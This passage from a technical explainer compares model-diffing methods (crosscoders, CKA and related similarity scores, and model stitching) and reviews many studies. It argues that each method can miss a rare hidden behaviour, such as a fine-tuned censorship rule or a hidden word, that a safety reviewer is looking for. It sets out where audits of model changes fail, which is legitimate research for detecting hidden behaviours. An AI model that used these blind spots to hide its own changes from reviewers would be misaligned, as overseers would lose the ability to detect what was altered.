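| Llama-3.2-1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Gemma-2-2B chat, before and after medical fine-tuning | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
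| Qwen-1.5B, before and after further reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

A stricter cutoff would make the false share under L1 even higher. In the first comparison, only 13 of the L1 latents had ratios below 0.2, compared with 301 of the BatchTopK latents.

BatchTopK prevents false differences, but it can also hide real ones. Of the 301 latents that passed the stricter scaling test, at least 167 were not labelled exclusive, since only 134 latents in that dictionary counted as exclusive by the lengths of their directions. The problem is clearer in the medical comparison, where BatchTopK labelled no latent exclusive to the medical model, although 13 had ratios below 0.2. This is probably because BatchTopK leaves the latent's direction with some length in the model that does not need it. A reviewer would conclude from the labels that medical training had added nothing, unless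 they also ran Latent Scaling.

Other researchers have adopted BatchTopK to avoid the artifacts, in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) and in *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026).

### Do the exclusive latents affect behaviour?

There is no known list of differences for any of these pairs of models, and Latent Scaling is the researchers' own measure. A second experiment is a more independent check because it measures how the latents affect the chat model's predictions.

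The researchers took the 3,176 exclusive latents from the L1 crosscoder and the 3,176 latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder that leaned furthest towards the chat model. They ranked each set by relative length and split it in half. They then repeated the earlier substitution experiment, adding one half's contributions at a time to the base model's activations. Latents that really belong to the chat model should close more of the gap in predictions.

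With BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens of a response and the bottom half closed 6%, so ranking latents by the length of their directions identified the ones that mattered. With L1, the top half did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes worse. But when the researchers ranked the same L1 latents by Latent Scaling, the top half did almost as well as BatchTopK's. The L1 crosscoder had learned useful latents, but ranking by length did not identify them.

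The top half of the BatchTopK set contained 1,588 latents, and at most 134 of them met the cutoff for being exclusive. The experiment does not show how much of the 50% came from the latents that met the cutoff. The others may well have contributed, in which case a reviewer should read past the cutoff in the ranking.

The exclusive BatchTopK latents were also easy to interpret. Some were active when a user stated something false or asked about the model's own feelings, and several related to different reasons for refusing. When steered with a latent for harmful requests, the chat model declined to explain how to make cheese, citing the need for safety precautions, but then described the process. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents most affected by the two artifacts were the hardest to interpret. Some of the uninterpretable exclusive latents in earlier comparisons may therefore have been artifacts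 too. The shortage of room in the dictionary is another possible explanation, and both could be true.

### Mirror-image latents

Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of exclusive latents in the L1 crosscoder, one for each model, that pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). They checked how often one latent in a pair was strongly active while the other was weak or inactive. In 60% of the pairs, the two latents were mainly active on different inputs, and in some they were almost never strongly active together. In other pairs, the two latents were active on many of the same inputs, as expected from Latent Decoupling.

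These pairs account for at most 109 of the 3,176 latents that looked exclusive to the chat model, so they explain only a small part of the false differences. However, decoupling can also spread the base model's version of a concept over several latents, which a search for matching pairs would miss.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found similar exclusive latents in a base model and its assistant version, and these latents were active on text about chatbots. The researchers suggest that the base model may already have a concept of an assistant refusing a request, and that fine-tuning ties this concept more closely to what the user asks for. The concept would then be active on different inputs in the two models, so the crosscoder would need separate latents for it.

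Such a pair is a false difference because both models have the direction. But a reviewer who dismisses it as an artifact could miss a change in when the model refuses.

The tied crosscoder is a variant designed for this situation. It gives each concept three strengths: one for when the concept is active in both models, one for when it is active only in the base model and one for when it is active only in the chat model. With b as the concept's direction in the base model and c as its direction in the chat model, its contributions to the two reconstructions are:

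base: (z_shared + z_base) b

chat: (z_shared + z_chat) c

The concept can now be active at different times in the two models and still count as one concept. A plain L1 penalty would again be the same for using z_base and z_chat together as for using z_shared, so the tied crosscoder adds an extra penalty on the separate strengths. After training, a researcher can compare how often z_chat and z_shared are active. If z_chat is active often and z_shared rarely, the concept is largely new to the chat model. If both are active often, the chat model probably applies an existing concept in new places.

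This design needs three sets of encoder weights for each concept, and if the extra penalty is too high, training may force unrelated concepts into one group.

### How one dictionary can make both errors

A crosscoder can leave out a real difference and report a false one in its place. Suppose an L1 crosscoder with λ = 0.5 has room for one more latent, and two concepts are active equally often. One is the shared concept from the shrinkage example, which contributes 1.0 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model. The other exists only in the chat model, where it contributes 0.7.

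At its best length, a latent for a concept of size t reduces the loss by (t − λ/2)² each time it is active. The reduction is 0.56 for the shared concept and 0.20 for the exclusive one, so the latent represents the shared concept. The latent's direction in the base model shrinks to zero, which makes it appear exclusive to the chat model. The reviewer therefore sees a shared concept falsely reported as exclusive and misses the concept that really is exclusive.

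The number of real differences can therefore be higher or lower than the number of exclusive latents. The number of exclusive latents also depends on how the dictionary is trained. Ognev and colleagues compared their SharedSAE with earlier joint dictionaries trained on the same four language models. All four models used most of SharedSAE's latents about equally. In the earlier dictionaries, a latent's activity tended to come almost entirely from one model in at least one pair. Since the models were the same, this contrast must come from the methods. SharedSAE's picture is not necessarily more accurate, because its training directly rewards sharing.

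Removing the preference for shared concepts does not solve the problem by itself. Minder and colleagues tried a version of BatchTopK that chose the active latents separately for each model, so that a shared latent no longer had an advantage for being useful in both. As expected, more latents looked exclusive to the chat model. But Latent Decoupling also increased, and the number of these latents that passed the scaling test did not rise. They conclude that the preference for sharing helps prevent false differences.

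The same preference is a drawback when the real difference is small. Kassem and colleagues studied models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing a false fact or hiding a particular word. They argue that BatchTopK crosscoders tend to miss such changes because they are rare and representing them does little to reduce the reconstruction error, so nearly all the active latents are shared.

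Labels can also be wrong when two models differ greatly. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. It concludes that the standard crosscoder overestimates how much two models share when their activations differ substantially.

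## Why can a similarity score stay high when a concept is missing?

A similarity score is calculated from all of the two models' activations, without a dictionary, so it can't miss a concept just because the concept has no latent. But centered kernel alignment (CKA), the most widely used score, gives each part of the activations a weight that grows with the square of its variance (how much it varies from input to input). A concept that appears on few inputs has little variance, so the score can stay close to 1 even when one model lacks the concept entirely.

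### What each score compares

All these scores start from the two models' tables of activations, with each neuron's average subtracted.

Linear CKA turns each of them into a new table with a row and a column for every input. The entry for inputs i and j is the dot product of the model's activations on the two, which is large when the model represents them alike. With K for model A's new table and L for model B's, the score is the cosine similarity between them:

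CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The size of the new tables doesn't depend on how many neurons the models have, so CKA can compare layers of different widths. Rotating a model's activation space doesn't affect the score, because every dot product stays the same. Multiplying all its activations by one number doesn't affect the score either, because this only rescales the whole table.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a direction in each model so that the activations along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and repeats this until no directions are left. The score is the average correlation. SVCCA (singular vector CCA) first discards the directions with the least variance, typically keeping enough to explain 99% of the total variance. PWCCA (projection-weighted CCA) gives more weight to directions that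 account for more of one model's activations.

Plain CCA gives the same score after any invertible linear map of a representation, even one that stretches some directions and shrinks others. Klabunde and colleagues describe a dispute over whether a similarity measure should ignore such maps. Supporters point out that the model's next linear layer could undo them, while critics reply that training does not proceed the same way on the original and transformed representations.

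Procrustes distance measures the squared distance that remains after rotating or reflecting one model's activations to bring them as close as possible to the other's. Like CKA, it does not change when either set of activations is rotated. It also does not depend on overall scale if the researcher first scales both sets to the same total size.

### How little a missing component counts

Suppose B is an exact copy of A except that it lacks some of A's components, where a component is a direction whose activations are uncorrelated with those along the others. A component with strength cᵢ on input i adds cᵢcⱼ to the entry Kᵢⱼ. Squaring that and summing over all pairs of inputs gives (Σcᵢ²)², which is proportional to the component's variance squared. Uncorrelated components do not overlap in this sum, so their squared variances simply add up. Since B's table contains only the components it kept,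 the cosine reduces to:

CKA = √(sum of squared variances, kept components / sum of squared variances, all components)

The same steps for Procrustes distance give a formula with variances instead of squared variances. The result is a cosine called normalized Bures similarity, and the Procrustes distance between rescaled activations is 2 minus twice that cosine.

Suppose A has one component with variance 10 and nine with variance 1. The variances sum to 19, and their squares sum to 109. The CCA column below averages over A's ten dimensions.

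| What B lacks | Share of A's variance lost | CKA | Normalized Bures similarity | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small component | 5% | 0.995 | 0.973 | 0.9 |
| All nine small components | 47% | 0.958 | 0.725 | 0.1 |
| The large component | 53% | 0.287 | 0.688 | 0.9 |

When B loses the nine small components, it loses almost half the variance, but CKA stays at 0.958. When B loses the large component instead, it loses only slightly more variance, but CKA falls to 0.287. Mean CCA counts every component equally, so of the three scores it responds most to the loss of small components and least to the loss of the large one. But if the researcher averages over B's dimensions instead of A's, mean CCA is 1 in every row, because A contains everything that B has.

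In practice, each model may have a concept that the other lacks. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derived formulas for a similar case, in which random noise of the same variance replaces one component. These formulas don't have the square root. CKA falls by the component's share of the sum of squared variances, and normalized Bures similarity falls by its share of the sum of variances. When noise replaces one small component in the example, CKA is 0.991 and normalized Bures similarity is 0.947. The formulas closely matched the scores that the researchers computed on brain recordings from five experiments with monkeys.

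Similarity scores are much less sensitive to rare concepts. Suppose A has the censorship rule as an eleventh component, active at strength 5 on one input in a thousand and inactive otherwise. Its variance is 5² × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.025. If B lacks the rule but otherwise matches A, CKA is 0.999997 and normalized Bures similarity is 0.9993. SVCCA with the usual 99% cutoff would discard the rule before comparing the networks, since it accounts for only 0.13% of the variance.

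The score depends on the choice of inputs. If half of the inputs are questions about the protest, the rule's variance rises to 6.25 and, with the other components unchanged, CKA drops to 0.86. But a reviewer would know to ask those questions only if they already suspected the rule. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the general point that two models can arrange one set of inputs identically and differ on another, so a claim that they match holds only for the kind of inputs used.

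### Deleting components from real networks

In the best-known demonstration on a trained network, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021, *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*) deleted the principal components of the last layer of BERT, an early language model, one after another, starting with the smallest. At each step they compared what was left with the original layer. They also trained a linear probe to tell positive from negative film reviews, to check how much useful information survived.

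A deletion counted as detectable if it changed the score by more than the typical distance between two BERT models trained from different random starts.

| Score | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then (80% at the start, 50% is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

BERT's layer has 768 dimensions, and CKA passed the threshold only when about 23 components remained. By then the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

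PWCCA did best in this test but failed another. When Ding and colleagues compared BERT models that differed only in their random initialization, PWCCA measured a greater distance between the two models' seventh layers than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. CKA did not have this problem. A reviewer who switched from CKA to PWCCA to avoid false equivalences would therefore get more false differences.

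The threshold also suits some comparisons better than others. Two models trained from different random starts already differ a good deal, and a real change has to stand out from those differences. A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights, so a much smaller drop in CKA could be informative when comparing the two. But the arithmetic for rare concepts still applies, and a drop of three parts in a million would be hard to distinguish from other small effects of fine-tuning.

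*Normalized Space Alignment* (Ebadulla, Gulati and Singh, 2024) repeated the deletion test on ResNet-18, an image classifier. Averaged over the first and last layers, CKA detected the loss only after 99% of the components had been deleted. The paper's own score, which compares the distances between inputs, detected it at about 90%. That is an improvement, but a network could still lose most of its components without detection.

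Cloos and colleagues started with random noise and adjusted it step by step until its similarity to a set of brain recordings was close to the maximum. For one dataset, from monkeys that had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots, the optimised data reached a CKA near 1 even though a decoder still identified the attended feature less accurately from it than from the real recordings. The optimisation had matched the largest components of the recordings first. In a separate test on the same dataset, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but not vice versa.

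The Procrustes score needed for the data to contain most of the task information varied between sets of recordings. A score a little above 0.5 was enough on one set, while another needed more than 0.8, so these results give no general cutoff for a good score.

### Chance agreement when inputs are few

CKA can also be high for models that have nothing in common. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the score between two tables of unrelated random numbers. When both have P columns and N rows, it simplifies to:

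CKA ≈ P / (P + N + 1)

With 4,096 neurons and 1,024 inputs, random activations score 0.80. With 100,000 inputs, they score 0.04. The score is inflated because the diagonal entries of K and L compare each input with itself, so these entries are always large, whatever the models represent. The inflation is usually smaller for real activations, which concentrate their variance in fewer directions than random numbers do. When a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, some linear map will normally fit any set of activations to any other, so CCA gives a perfect score.

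Murphy and colleagues shuffled brain recordings so that they no longer matched the images that produced them. For one type of recording, the ordinary CKA between the brain and an image classifier was the same before and after shuffling. A debiased version of CKA, which leaves out the diagonal entries, correctly gave about zero for the shuffled data. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that measuring only some of a system's neurons distorts both SVCCA and CKA.

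The name CKA is used for several different calculations. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, found 12 variants in the published code of five papers, and the variants gave widely different scores for the same pair of datasets.

Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) also study sampling error in *Centered Kernel Distance*. They prove that CKA and the squared Procrustes distance have no unbiased estimator when a researcher has only a sample of inputs and neurons. Centered kernel distance, which measures how far apart K and L are instead of the angle between them, does have one. With M inputs and N neurons, its error shrinks in proportion to 1/M + 1/N, however complicated the inputs are. When the researchers compared brain areas and image networks using small samples, the estimates were so uncertain that they could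 easily have led to what the paper calls "false equivalences" between different systems.

Even with a better estimate, large components dominate the squared centered kernel distance, as they dominate CKA. In the worked example, removing a small component adds 1 unit to this distance, and removing the large one adds 100. Xiong and colleagues do not present their distance as better than other measures, and they recommend using several together.

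### Are large models converging on one representation?

These weaknesses matter most in the debate over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as neural networks grow more capable, they converge on a single way of representing the world, even when one learns from text and another from images. Much of the evidence for this consists of similarity scores that rise with model size. If the hypothesis held for everything a model represents, concepts that only one model has would become rarer with each generation, and a reviewer would have less reason to look for them.

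Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that part of this rise is chance agreement. Larger models have wider layers, which inflates CKA as described above. They also have more layers, and researchers often report only the best match among all pairs of layers, which is higher by chance when there are more pairs. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one model hundreds of times, repeated the search for the best match each time, and rescaled the real score so that zero meant it was no higher than the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores.

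Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairings of a language model with a vision model, using 1,024 captioned images. It lowered CKA's correlation with the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and that of Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a score that counts how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement.

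*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global score that ignores exact distances. For each model, it connects all the inputs using links with the shortest possible total length, then counts the links that the two models share. This score also rose with model size after the correction, and it tracked neighbour overlap almost perfectly across the 204 pairings.

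You and colleagues found less agreement when they also required the length of each shared link to match. The scores fell to 35 to 39% of their original values when a 10% mismatch in length cut a link's weight to 37%, and to less than 6% when a 1% mismatch cut the weight by the same amount. A stricter rule can only lower the scores, so the drop itself proves little, but the upward trend with model size also flattened.

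*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questions whether networks agree even on which inputs are neighbours. With only 1,024 images to choose from, an input's ten nearest neighbours may be only loosely related to it, because nothing closer is available. One vision model and one language model shared 13.5% of neighbours when choosing from 1,024 captioned images, but only 0.8% when choosing from 15 million. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two language models, still agreed on 35 to 62% of neighbours in the larger collections.

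Koepke and colleagues also provide the clearest case of the worked example in real networks. They compared CKA with a version of representational similarity analysis (RSA) that ranks all pairs of inputs by distance in each model and correlates the rankings. CKA between vision and language models was 83 to 92% of its level between two vision models, while RSA was only 51 to 58% of its level. Three components carried 80% of the weight in CKA. With just those three, the RSA between the two kinds of model was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as the researchers added the rest. Each model organised the smaller components consistently, so they were not noise. The two kinds of model agreed on broad categories but arranged the details differently, and CKA mostly measured the categories.

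Language models do seem to share much of their fine structure with each other. Koepke and colleagues compared six from different families using written descriptions of images, and RSA within single image categories was between 0.94 and 0.98. But these scores are again averages over thousands of ordinary inputs, so a rule about one political topic would hardly affect them.

### When the scores are too low

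A similarity score can also be low when no concept is missing. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) consider two networks that represent exactly the same concepts but pack them differently into fewer neurons than there are concepts. This makes unrelated concepts overlap, and the overlaps differ between the networks. If each network assigns directions to n concepts in m dimensions independently and at random, CKA is roughly m/(m + n). For 1,000 concepts in 100 dimensions, that is about 0.09, although someone could still recover every concept from either network as long as few are active at once.

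In simulations, some pairs of networks that shared only part of their concepts had higher similarity scores than pairs that shared all of them, because the networks that shared all their concepts packed them more tightly. A low score therefore doesn't prove that one network has concepts the other lacks.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that random, independent directions are the worst case. Networks trained in similar ways may pack their concepts similarly. The effect should be small between a base model and its fine-tuned version, because fine-tuning starts from the existing directions. It is a more serious concern for models from different developers.

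To test whether this happens in practice, Liu and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on pairs of vision models. In most cases, one model's latents predicted the other model's activations better than its own raw activations did. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) reports similar gains, both between vision models and between models and brains. However, Liu and colleagues trained the autoencoders on both models jointly and required each model's latents to reconstruct the other's activations. This training favours latents for shared concepts, as with the universal dictionaries for vision models, so some of the extra agreement may come from the method.

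### An average over every possible question

The main defence of these scores is that nobody designed them to list concepts. Despite their results, Liu and colleagues think the scores correctly measure how similar two sets of activations are, and that it is a mistake to read them as measuring how many concepts two models share.

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) makes this defence precise. It considers a linear readout trained on each model to predict the same random target values, one for each input. Several popular scores equal the similarity between the two models' readouts, averaged over many such sets of targets. The scores differ mainly in how they penalise large weights in the readout. Whether a question touches on a censored topic is only one of the possible targets, so it has almost no influence on the average.

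An overall average such as CKA can match corresponding layers in two models that differ only in their random initialization, and researchers use it to align models before comparing them in more detail. But as *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) points out, most such scores cannot tell a user what makes two models similar or different, so a safety reviewer who saw a score of 0.7 would not know where to look for the differences.

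Benchmarks also judge similarity scores mainly as summaries. *ReSi* (2024) evaluated 24 scores with six tests on language, vision and graph models. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, describes their performance as very dependent on the task. Some of the tests check whether pairs of models with lower similarity also differ more in accuracy or in their outputs. A concept that changes one answer in a thousand would barely affect either, so a score could do well on these tests and still miss the concept.

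## Why can two models be joined when they rely on different information?

Model stitching tests whether one model can use another's activations, whereas a similarity score only compares the two sets. Stitching runs the first layers of model A, then a small trained map, then the last layers of model B. The result is usually a change in accuracy, which is easy to understand. But the joined network can work perfectly even when A and B respond to entirely different features of the input, because the map can learn to turn A's categories into activations that B's last layers can use.

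### How stitching works

Most research on stitching as a way to compare models uses image classifiers. The researcher cuts both models at a chosen layer and keeps the first part of A, the sender, and the last part of B, the receiver. The stitch that connects them is usually an affine map, which multiplies the sender's activations h by a matrix W and adds a constant vector c:

s(h) = Wh + c

The same map applies at every position in a convolutional network's grid of activations across the image, or to every token in a transformer. The researcher trains W and c while keeping the weights of A and B fixed, then runs the joined network on test images. If B alone classifies 94% of them correctly and the joined network classifies 92% correctly, the stitching penalty is 2 percentage points. A penalty of about zero or less counts as success.

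Researchers train the stitch towards one of three targets. In the table, a(x) and b(x) are the activations of models A and B at the cut for input x, and B_end is B's layers after the cut.

| Target | What training brings closer together |
|---|---|
| True labels | The joined network's output, B_end(s(a(x))), and the correct class of x |
| The receiver's outputs | The joined network's output and B's own output on x, B_end(b(x)) |
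| The receiver's activations (direct matching) | The stitched activations, s(a(x)), and B's own, b(x) |

*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) tested all three methods on networks that differed only in their random initialization. Training on labels and training on the receiver's outputs gave highly correlated results, and accuracy usually stayed close to the receiver's own. Direct matching did worse and failed badly at several layers.

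### Why a working stitch might mean shared information

*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) supports the idea that good networks learn similar representations. Error rose by at most about 3 percentage points when they stitched together image classifiers that had started from different random weights, and by at most about 5 when they stitched classifiers trained with labels to ones trained without. To check that the stitch was not doing the classifying itself, they also tried an untrained sender, and error rose much more, especially at later layers. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, reason that if two representations can serve similar purposes, then in some sense they encode similar information.

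Bansal and colleagues saw it as an advantage that stitching ignores irrelevant features. Adding 1,000 random numbers to a model's activations would lower CKA, but a stitch can discard them.

A stitch can discard an exclusive concept in the same way. Suppose A has the censorship rule, B lacks it, and the two models otherwise match. A stitch from A into B can drop the rule's direction, and the joined network then answers exactly as B does. Stitching B into A might reveal the difference, but only if the test includes questions that trigger the rule. If one question in a thousand triggers it, accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points.

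In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove a general version of this. If B's last layers make the best possible use of their input, a perfect stitch from A into B exists exactly when A's activations contain all the information about the task's answers that B's do. A's activations may contain more, so they recommend stitching in both directions. Even perfect stitches in both directions show only that the models match on that task.

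In experiments on 12,459 pairs of layers from image classifiers, many pairs stitched well even though neither layer's activations could be reconstructed accurately from the other's. Pairs also generally looked more alike when the joined network had to sort images into 20 broad groups than when it had to tell 100 classes apart.

### Colour models joined to shape models

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested the inference on models whose information they controlled. They added coloured backgrounds to MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The receiver learned to recognise digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, so colour could not help it. One sender learned to identify the background colour while the digits varied at random. Another sender received only patches of colour, without digits.

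The researchers trained and tested the stitches on images in which each digit always had the same background colour, so either feature gave the right answer. On these images, the digit model scored 97.8% alone and 99.9% with the early layers of the colour-patch model in front of it. Joining the other colour model to the digit model also gave a higher score than the digit model alone, at every layer where the researchers joined them.

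A model trained on colour might still pass on information about shape without using it. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues removed the digits from the test as well. The new receiver had learned ordinary greyscale MNIST, scoring 99.0%. They trained and tested the stitch on patches of colour alone, assigning each colour to one of the receiver's ten digit classes. The joined network scored 100% at every layer.

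They then replaced the sender with random numbers. They drew ten random vectors, one per class, and used 6,000 noisy copies of each as training activations. A stitch into the digit model again matched or beat that model's own accuracy.

Results on larger networks were more mixed. The researchers cut ResNet-50, an image classifier, at six points. One version was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and tends to rely on texture. Another was trained on stylised copies of the photographs in which local texture does not indicate the class, which pushes a model towards using shape. A third was trained to identify ten kinds of bird from spectrograms of their songs.

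| Sender and receiver | Receiver alone | Joined at the earliest cut | Joined at the last cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet model into shape model | 60.2% | 58.4% | 74.3% |
| Shape model into ImageNet model | 76.1% | 10.6% | 49.2% |
| ImageNet model (ten classes) into bird-song model | 78.0% | 15.4% | 88.4% |
| Clustered noise into ImageNet model | 76.1% | 4.8% | 100% |

The bird-song result is less impressive than the noise result. The joined network beat the bird-song model's own accuracy only at the last cut, where only the receiver's final classification layer remains. In the noise case, the joined network reached 96.6% at the third cut, with much of the ImageNet model still in place.

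### One map can move ten classes anywhere

Smith and colleagues suggest that these stitches work because the sender's activations form well-separated clusters, one for each class. Suppose the sender's activations average (1, 0) on red patches and (0, 1) on green ones, and the receiver's last layers classify (5, 2) as the digit 0 and (1, 4) as the digit 1. A matrix W with the columns (5, 2) and (1, 4) maps red to 0 and green to 1. Swapping the columns maps red to 1 and green to 0 just as easily, so the stitch can succeed even if red and 0 have nothing in common.

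With ten classes, let m₁ to m₁₀ be the sender's average activations for each class and t₁ to t₁₀ any ten targets that the receiver recognises. The stitch has to satisfy:

W(mᵢ − m₁) = tᵢ − t₁ for every other class i, with c = t₁ − Wm₁

A solution always exists if none of the nine differences on the left is a linear combination of the others. The differences between ten random vectors with dozens of dimensions will almost certainly meet this condition. Real inputs are scattered around their class average, and W maps that scatter too, so the clusters must also be tight compared with the distances between them, which is all that training on labels requires.

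Two of the MNIST experiments fit the explanation. In one, the researchers stitched a model to itself but shifted the labels by one, so that an image of a 7 had to be classified as an 8. The stitching also worked here, especially at later layers. In the other, they spread out the clusters of random activations by doubling the noise from 0.5 to 1.0, which lowered the joined network's accuracy from 99.7% to 96.0%. The receiver alone reached 98%.

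The algebra is exact only where the activations form a single vector, as they do just before the final classification layer. At earlier cuts in a convolutional network, the stitch must apply the same small map at every position in the grid, so it has less freedom. This may be why the noise failed at the first two cuts of the ImageNet model, although Smith and colleagues think longer training might have helped.

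Even an untrained sender can produce separated clusters. When the researchers passed colour patches through an untrained network and stitched it into the greyscale MNIST model, accuracy was again 100% at every layer, because random layers can keep different colours apart. Bansal and colleagues' untrained sender failed, but it had to separate photographs of objects, which is much harder. Their control therefore shows that the stitch could not solve that task alone, but it does not show that two senders that pass have learned the same thing.

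The argument gets weaker as the number of classes grows. An affine map on activations with d dimensions can send at most d + 1 points to arbitrary places. Ten classes fit within this limit, but a language model's output can be any of tens of thousands of tokens, and its activations often have only a few thousand dimensions. A working stitch between two language models would therefore be better evidence that they broadly agree than one between two ten-class models.

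### What if the stitch learns a different task?

In the tests with greyscale digits, random activations, bird song and shifted labels, the stitch learned a different task from the receiver's. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this departs from normal practice, but they needed it to exclude hidden information about shape. Bansal and colleagues compared models on a task that both could solve, and someone comparing two image classifiers would not train a stitch to label photographs as birdsong. Smith and colleagues' tests therefore show that a stitch can succeed without shared information, but not how often that happens in ordinary comparisons.

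The first colour experiment is closer to normal practice, since both models could solve the task, but its colour models may have passed on the digit's shape. Smith and colleagues found that a linear probe could identify greyscale digits from an untrained ResNet-18 with 98% accuracy at the first cut and 83% at the last. So the colour models may have had information about shape even though they did not use it. The experiment is best read as evidence about what the models used, and stitching did not reveal that they relied on different features.

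Some stitches clearly carry more than class membership. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) joined DINOv2 to SigLIP 2, a newer version of the caption-trained vision model SigLIP. They trained the stitch without labels on 1.1 million general images, so that the joined network reproduced the receiver's final activations. A linear classifier trained on top identified 53.8% of satellite images correctly, compared with 54.7% for a stitch trained on satellite images. On animal species, the general stitch did slightly better. A stitch that only lined up the class averages of one task would be unlikely to transfer this well, so the two models probably share a good deal.

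The same experiments also show that a stitch can succeed because two models differ. To check whether the extra layer caused any gains, Mai and colleagues inserted an identical stitch into each model on its own. With this stitch near the end of the network, DINOv2 scored 69.9% on the satellite images and SigLIP 2 scored 68.9%. The joined networks scored 71.8% and 72.2%, depending on which model came first. The researchers conclude that the models have complementary strengths. Stitching two models without a drop in performance therefore doesn't prove that they are equivalent.

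### Matching the activations directly

One proposed fix is to train the stitch to reproduce the receiver's usual activations, not just its answers. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) recommends this method, called direct matching, instead of training on labels.

The first test was very easy, since every layer in a network should be most similar to itself. Stitches trained on labels identified the right layer only 64% of the time in ResNet-18 and 24% in a small vision transformer, while direct matching was right every time. Finding the corresponding layer in a second network was harder. In ResNet-18, direct matching succeeded in 66% of cases and training on labels in 35%, but both failed in about nine cases out of ten in the transformer.

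Hernandez and colleagues had noticed that late layers of one network stitch well into much earlier layers of another. They suspected that the stitch was "hacking" the receiver with unrealistic activations, but their measurements were inconclusive. They also considered that the stitch might work because it needs to pass on only the class. Balogh and Jelasity tested for unrealistic activations by training a detector for each layer to recognise its normal activations. The detectors could often separate stitched activations from normal ones completely, even when the joined network was highly accurate. This sometimes happened even when a layer was stitched to itself and training started from a map that changed nothing. With direct matching, the successful stitches produced normal activations.

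Direct matching therefore prevents one kind of false match, but it can still miss an exclusive concept. If A contains everything in B plus the censorship rule, a map from A to B can fit perfectly. A map from B to A has extra error because B lacks the rule, but that error is proportional to the rule's variance, which was only 0.13% of the total in the earlier CKA example. Jiralerspong and Bricken's exclusivity score for latents also relies on a linear map, so how well such a map fits matters outside stitching too.

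Direct matching also fails to distinguish some models that rely on different features. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, trained a sender on small CIFAR-10 photographs with added pixels whose colour revealed the class. The sender did little better than chance without those pixels. The receiver had learned from ordinary photographs. When both features were available, stitches into the receiver's later layers worked well with all three training targets.

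The class averages probably also explain this result. Late layers of a classifier tend to gather each class into a tight cluster, so reproducing the receiver's activations there is close to reproducing ten points, one per class. Similarity often stayed low for more layers with direct matching than with the other targets, but in the transformers the researchers tested, it was still high by the last layer.

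### Training on inputs that the first model cannot tell apart

Athanasiadis and colleagues propose a different fix, invariance-aware stitching, which changes the training images. For each photograph, they start from random noise and adjust it over 200 steps until the sender's activations at the cut nearly match those for the photograph. They train the stitch on these artificial images, with the receiver's outputs or activations for those images as the target. Then they test the joined network on ordinary photographs.

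Suppose the sender identifies cats by a red pixel, while the receiver uses features of the cat itself. An artificial image with little more than the red pixel can reproduce the sender's activations for a cat photograph, but the receiver will not respond to it as it does to a cat. A stitch trained on such images learns to reproduce that response, so the joined network's output differs from the receiver's on real photographs of cats. If both models rely on the same features, they both respond to the artificial image as they would to a cat, and the stitch learns the right map.

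The method cannot use true labels as the target. The artificial image keeps the original photograph's label and produces nearly the same activations in the sender, so training would hardly change. In the experiments, similarity scores stayed high for stitches trained on labels.

With the other targets, the joined network's agreement with the receiver quickly dropped to chance when the sender relied on coloured pixels. Agreement fell less when the sender had learned from ordinary photographs, and least when the researchers stitched the receiver to itself. They also added coloured pixels that neither model had seen in training. Ordinary stitches learned to use these pixels with every target, while invariance-aware stitches mostly did not.

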